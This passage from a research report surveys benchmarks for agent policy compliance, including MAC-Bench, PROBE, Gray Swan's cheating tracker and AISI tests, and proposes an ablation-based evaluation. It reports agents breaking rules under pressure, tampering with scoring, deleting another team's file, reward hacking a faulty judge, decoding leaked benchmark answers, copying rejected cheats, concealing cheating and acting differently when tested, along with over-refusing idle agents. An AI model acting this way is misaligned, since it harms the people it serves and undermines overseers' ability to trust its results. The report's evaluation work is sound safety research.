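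| Success rate | 90% | 40% | 83% |
| Compliance rate | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| Compliance-weighted success (α = 1) | 54% | 40% | 79% |
| Violations per state-changing call | 57% (40 of 70) | No calls | 11% (5 of 47) |
| Wrongful refusals | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Omitted duties | 50% | 100% | 10% |

For simplicity, each conversation here is either compliant or not, and the compliance rate covers only forbidden acts. The idle agent therefore gets a perfect score even though it makes none of the transfers.

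The hasty agent has the best success rate, the idle agent has the best compliance rate, and the careful agent has the best combined score. The combined score depends on α, so whoever sets α decides how heavily violations count. If α rises to 2, the hasty agent's score drops to 18%, below the idle agent's 40%.

Another weakness of CSR is that it multiplies two averages. An agent that succeeds in half its runs and complies in half scores 25% whether all of its successful runs complied or none did. It is safer to count the runs that both succeed and comply, as Cao and colleagues did. If we leave the transfers aside, the hasty agent then scores 60%, the idle agent 40% and the careful agent 80%.

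### MAC-Bench: compliance under pressure

MAC-Bench tests whether agents follow rules when someone pushes them to finish the task. Models build most of the benchmark. One extracts checkable rules, 847 in total, from laws and standards, including the European Union's data protection law and AI Act, China's data protection law and public lists of software weaknesses. Another writes tasks in which following a rule gets in the way of the goal, and a third writes the simulated databases, web services and files. The environment logs everything the agent does while it works on the task. An auditor, which can be fixed code or a model, checks the whole log against the rules, so it can catch an agent that skipped encryption or read private data it didn't need.

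The tasks apply four kinds of pressure. Authority makes the request seem to come from someone like a chief executive, urgency adds a tight deadline, empathy adds a personal appeal, and obfuscation makes the instructions vague. Across six models, authority lowered compliance most, by 48.8 percentage points on average, followed by obfuscation (38.4), urgency (34.7) and empathy (28.8). GPT-5's compliance fell from 99.1% without pressure to 40.2% under authority.

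The main comparison covered twelve models under authority and urgency together. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Success | Compliance | CSR | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 63.0 |
| Gemini-3 | 97.1% | 28.4% | 27.6% | 68.7 |
| Claude-3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% | 43.1% | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% | 18.6% | 74.1 |
| Claude-3 | 91.4% | 52.1% | 47.6% | 39.3 |
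| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 67.1 |

The last column is the "Machiavellian gap", which is meant to capture agents that protect their success by sacrificing the rules. Its formula compares performance without pressure (base) and with it (adv):

MG = |(CR_base − CR_adv) − (SR_base − SR_adv)|

Using the absolute value is a mistake, or at least misleading. If an agent's compliance stays at 98% under pressure while its success falls from 98% to 50% because it refuses to cut corners, its gap is 48 points. That is worse than Claude-3's gap, even though the agent behaved as an airline would want. The table avoids this problem because Zhao and colleagues calculated its gaps as success minus compliance, reasoning that both were nearly perfect without pressure. The name also implies more than the number can support, since a gap would appear even if a long, emotional request simply distracted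 the agent from the rule.

Zhao and colleagues describe a pervasive trade-off between success and compliance. Pressure does produce a trade-off, sharply reducing compliance while barely changing success. But across the twelve models, the more successful ones tended to comply more (the correlation is about 0.5), so a company choosing between models doesn't necessarily have to sacrifice success for compliance, or compliance for success.

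Compliance varied widely with how the agent was built. GPT-4o complied 72.1% of the time in a simple ReAct loop but 38.5% in AutoGen, which divides the work among several agents. Its success rate was 88.5% in the loop and 96.8% in AutoGen. Zhao and colleagues suggest that splitting a task into subtasks leaves no agent clearly responsible for compliance. The setups also differ in their prompts and roles, so this is only one possible explanation. The main comparison used AutoGen, so the models it tested, all old by late 2026, might well comply more often in a simpler setup.

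The authority results also raise a question about what counts as a violation. A chief executive can't waive data protection law but may be entitled to waive the company's own policy. A test of norm-following has to specify who can make exceptions, or it will mark agents down for accepting legitimate ones.

### PROBE: violations that the customer can't see

MAC-Bench generates its tasks before the agent starts work. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model to play a customer and look for violations as the conversation unfolds. The tested agent books flights in a simulated system with eight tools and 20 policies. The customer model receives only the agent's replies, while the scoring code checks the full record of messages, tool calls and results.

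Some violations appear only in the record of tool calls, so a reader who checks just the agent's replies will miss them. In one conversation, the customer asked for a flight without saying where it should start. The agent asked for the origin, but it had already called the search tool without that required field.

A fixed set of scripted conversations exposed violations of one of the 20 policies. The best of the trained customer models exposed 11 when fixed code did the scoring, and a larger untrained model exposed seven. A model that simply cooperated and tried to complete its bookings exposed 12, because it got further into the booking process.

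A cautious agent can look safer than it is if it never reaches the point where it could break a rule. Over 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches. In one conversation the customer kept asking to book for eight people, but the agent never called the booking tool, so it is unknown whether it would have respected the passenger limit. A compliance score should therefore come with a count of the rules that the test put the agent in a position to break.

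PROBE also shows that a model trained on rewards from a model judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Four of the policies needed judgement, which a language model supplied during training. Two of the researchers later labelled 208 of these cases by hand and agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge's labels matched theirs in only 39.6% of the cases. Under one training method, the number of missing confirmations that the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302, and fixed code verified none of them. The customer model had learned to produce conversations that the judge misclassified. Training an agent to satisfy a faulty judge might cause the opposite error, producing an agent that only appears to comply.

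Correcting the scores did not change the ranking of the methods in this case. Model judges can also be much better than this. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked them against human review and found them highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks. Another solution is to make violations easy for code to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known shortcuts into tasks so that a program can check whether the agent took one. The results are reliable for the shortcuts that the designer thought of.

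### Gray Swan's test of cheating

The most recent comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's own test, launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging the results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

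Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This resembles breaking an unstated social norm more than a written policy, and a low score is no evidence that an agent would follow an airline's refund rules.

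The range of scores is too wide to be explained by chance, but small differences near the top mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which stops developers from training on them but makes the items harder for outsiders to check.

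The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a similar test. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the five models in the institute's July cybersecurity tests tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and the three from OpenAI did so more often than the two from Anthropic. In Gray Swan's test, newer OpenAI models cheated least. The two tests used different models and tasks, so neither ranking supports a general conclusion about the companies. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the model that reviews the runs can miss cases.

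### When the test is wrong

A compliance score can mislead because the test measures the wrong thing or because its answer key is faulty. Scoring by the final database in τ²-bench measures the wrong thing, because an agent can reach the right outcome without a required step, as happened in many of Kang and colleagues' telecom runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) nevertheless holds that this kind of scoring captures whether an agent carried out the correct sequence of actions.

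Even a check of the final state can pass an agent that failed. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring code resets the database, replays the correct solution and never restores the state the agent left. A harness that scored the run after this replay compared the correct solution's result with itself.

Ambiguous rules cause a different kind of error. Cao found that seven of the 50 τ²-bench airline tasks depend on clauses with more than one defensible reading. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its trials on these tasks and 64.5% on the others, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each scored only about five points lower on the ambiguous tasks. One clause mentions compensating a customer after changing or cancelling a reservation. Agents read the change or cancellation as a condition for compensation and withheld it, but the correct action in the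 answer key was to pay. Only one of 24 trials succeeded on the two tasks that depend on this clause.

There are only seven tasks, so part of the difference may come from their difficulty. But the benchmark's 2026 revision changed all seven, which suggests that something was wrong with them. It changed the customers' scripts and the answers without clarifying the policy, so one task now permits the upgrade-then-change workaround for basic-economy tickets and another forbids it under the same clause. Cao recommends checking the policy for gaps before writing any answers, and accepting several outcomes where the policy is unclear. Violation rates need the same care, since NOMOS's airline figure differs between the two readings of the confirmation rule.

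Labels can also be wrong when the rule is clear. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) audited compliance labels for τ-bench runs and found that the labelling code treated a flight from JFK as one the user had never named, because the user had said "New York". *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes cases in which the same error affects both the reference answers and the replay meant to verify them, so the two agree and the error goes unnoticed.

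Another danger is that the agent has access to the answers. The US standards agency, NIST, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in a realistic setting. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them. Fresh tasks, such as those MAC-Bench generates for each run, reduce this risk.

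The Opus example also shows that a model can recognise a test. If an agent follows rules more carefully when it thinks it is being tested, every score described so far overstates how well it follows them in real use. Testers can check for this by giving the agent the same request in an obvious test setting and in one built from realistic records. Asking the agent is less reliable, because models in the UK institute's tests didn't always admit to cheating.

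Finally, many compliance rates are based on very few events. When Yu and colleagues ran their gate with Llama 3.3 70B, the airline violation rate fell from 86.9% of state-changing calls to 7.1%. The 7.1% is two calls out of 28, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 23%. The fall is real, but the figure is too imprecise to help choose between two good gates.

### What is hardly tested

Most tests tell the agent its norms at the start and finish within one session. NormGym and the debate experiments with arbitrary norms make agents work out the rules themselves, but they use small simulated groups that react immediately. An agent in an office might get only one irritated reply, a week after its mistake.

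*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers a good model for testing what agents learn from sanctions. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, which could see a record of their teammates' work. Some experiments changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, although they rarely did so when working alone. Seeing the cheat apparently taught the agents how to do it, and the rejection only partly deterred them. The norm against cheating is familiar, but the same method would work with invented norms.

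Almost no experiments test whether an agent retains norms over weeks. ConPACT and similar experiments compress long histories into a single session. Ordinary benchmarks are even less suitable because, as Salle and colleagues argue, their goal is fixed and the user adds nothing along the way. Over a real month of work, a customer would add instructions, forget some of them and contradict others.

Norm revision has had little testing with language-model agents (SocialBot is a symbolic program). A proper test would check that an agent follows a norm and then stops once the person has withdrawn it. Without the second check, an agent that would keep following a withdrawn norm can still look very compliant.

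Justified exceptions are harder still to test, because most scoring counts every broken rule as a failure. A rescue robot that enters a forbidden zone to save someone would lose points. A fair test would require people with authority over the norm to agree beforehand which cases qualify as exceptions. It would also need cases that resemble exceptions but don't qualify, in which a customer pretends to have an emergency.

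### An evaluation that removes one part at a time

If an agent with a norm store, a workflow, a verifier and a gate does better than a plain agent, that result does not show which part helped. The evaluation proposed here combines features of existing studies and would address this problem, along with the gaps above.

The agent would work for the same invented airline customers for a simulated month. Some norms would come from the policy, some from customers' instructions and some only from complaints. Most would be arbitrary, so that a model couldn't know them from training. Halfway through, customers would withdraw or narrow some of their instructions. For each norm, the tester would include a request it forbids, a similar request it permits and, where it makes sense, a duty and an agreed exception. The tester would then run the full system and versions that each lack one part.

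| Part removed | What the agent uses instead | Where a difference should appear | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm discovery | Its general knowledge | Norms that only complaints reveal | Violations and wrongful refusals on new requests |
| Separate norm store | The ordinary, compacted history | Requests weeks after the instruction | Violations by age of the norm |
| Rules for conflicts | The model's own judgement | Requests after a norm has changed | Share of decisions that follow the current norm |
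| Workflow | The policy text | Tasks with a required order of steps | Omitted duties and half-finished changes |
| Gate or verifier | No check before a call | Forbidden calls | Violations per state-changing call, with blocked attempts listed separately |

The tester should remove each part from the full agent and also add each part on its own to the plain agent. Removal alone can miss a part's effect, because a gate and a verifier may block the same forbidden change, and taking away either one will then seem to make no difference. Adding parts one at a time can also miss an effect. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the workflow graph and the verifier each did little alone but worked well together.

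Several controls would rule out simpler explanations for the agent's behavior. One version of the agent should get the same number of extra model calls but no norms, and another should get irrelevant norms of the same length. A third should get the correct current norm just before each decision. If that version still breaks the norm, improving how the agent discovers or remembers norms won't fix the problem.

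Fixed code should do as much of the scoring as possible, and someone other than the gate's designers should write that code from the policy. If a test needs a judge model, people should label a sample of its verdicts for each rule, because 65% of the flags PROBE's judge raised were correct for one rule and none were correct for another.

The number of runs needs planning too. Suppose the full system breaks a norm in 10% of relevant runs and a version with one part missing does so in 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

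n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

independent runs. Repeated trials of the same task aren't independent. With four trials per task and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, to 490 runs on about 123 tasks. Using the same tasks for every version would bring that down somewhat, but the airline part of τ²-bench, with its 50 tasks, would probably still be too small.
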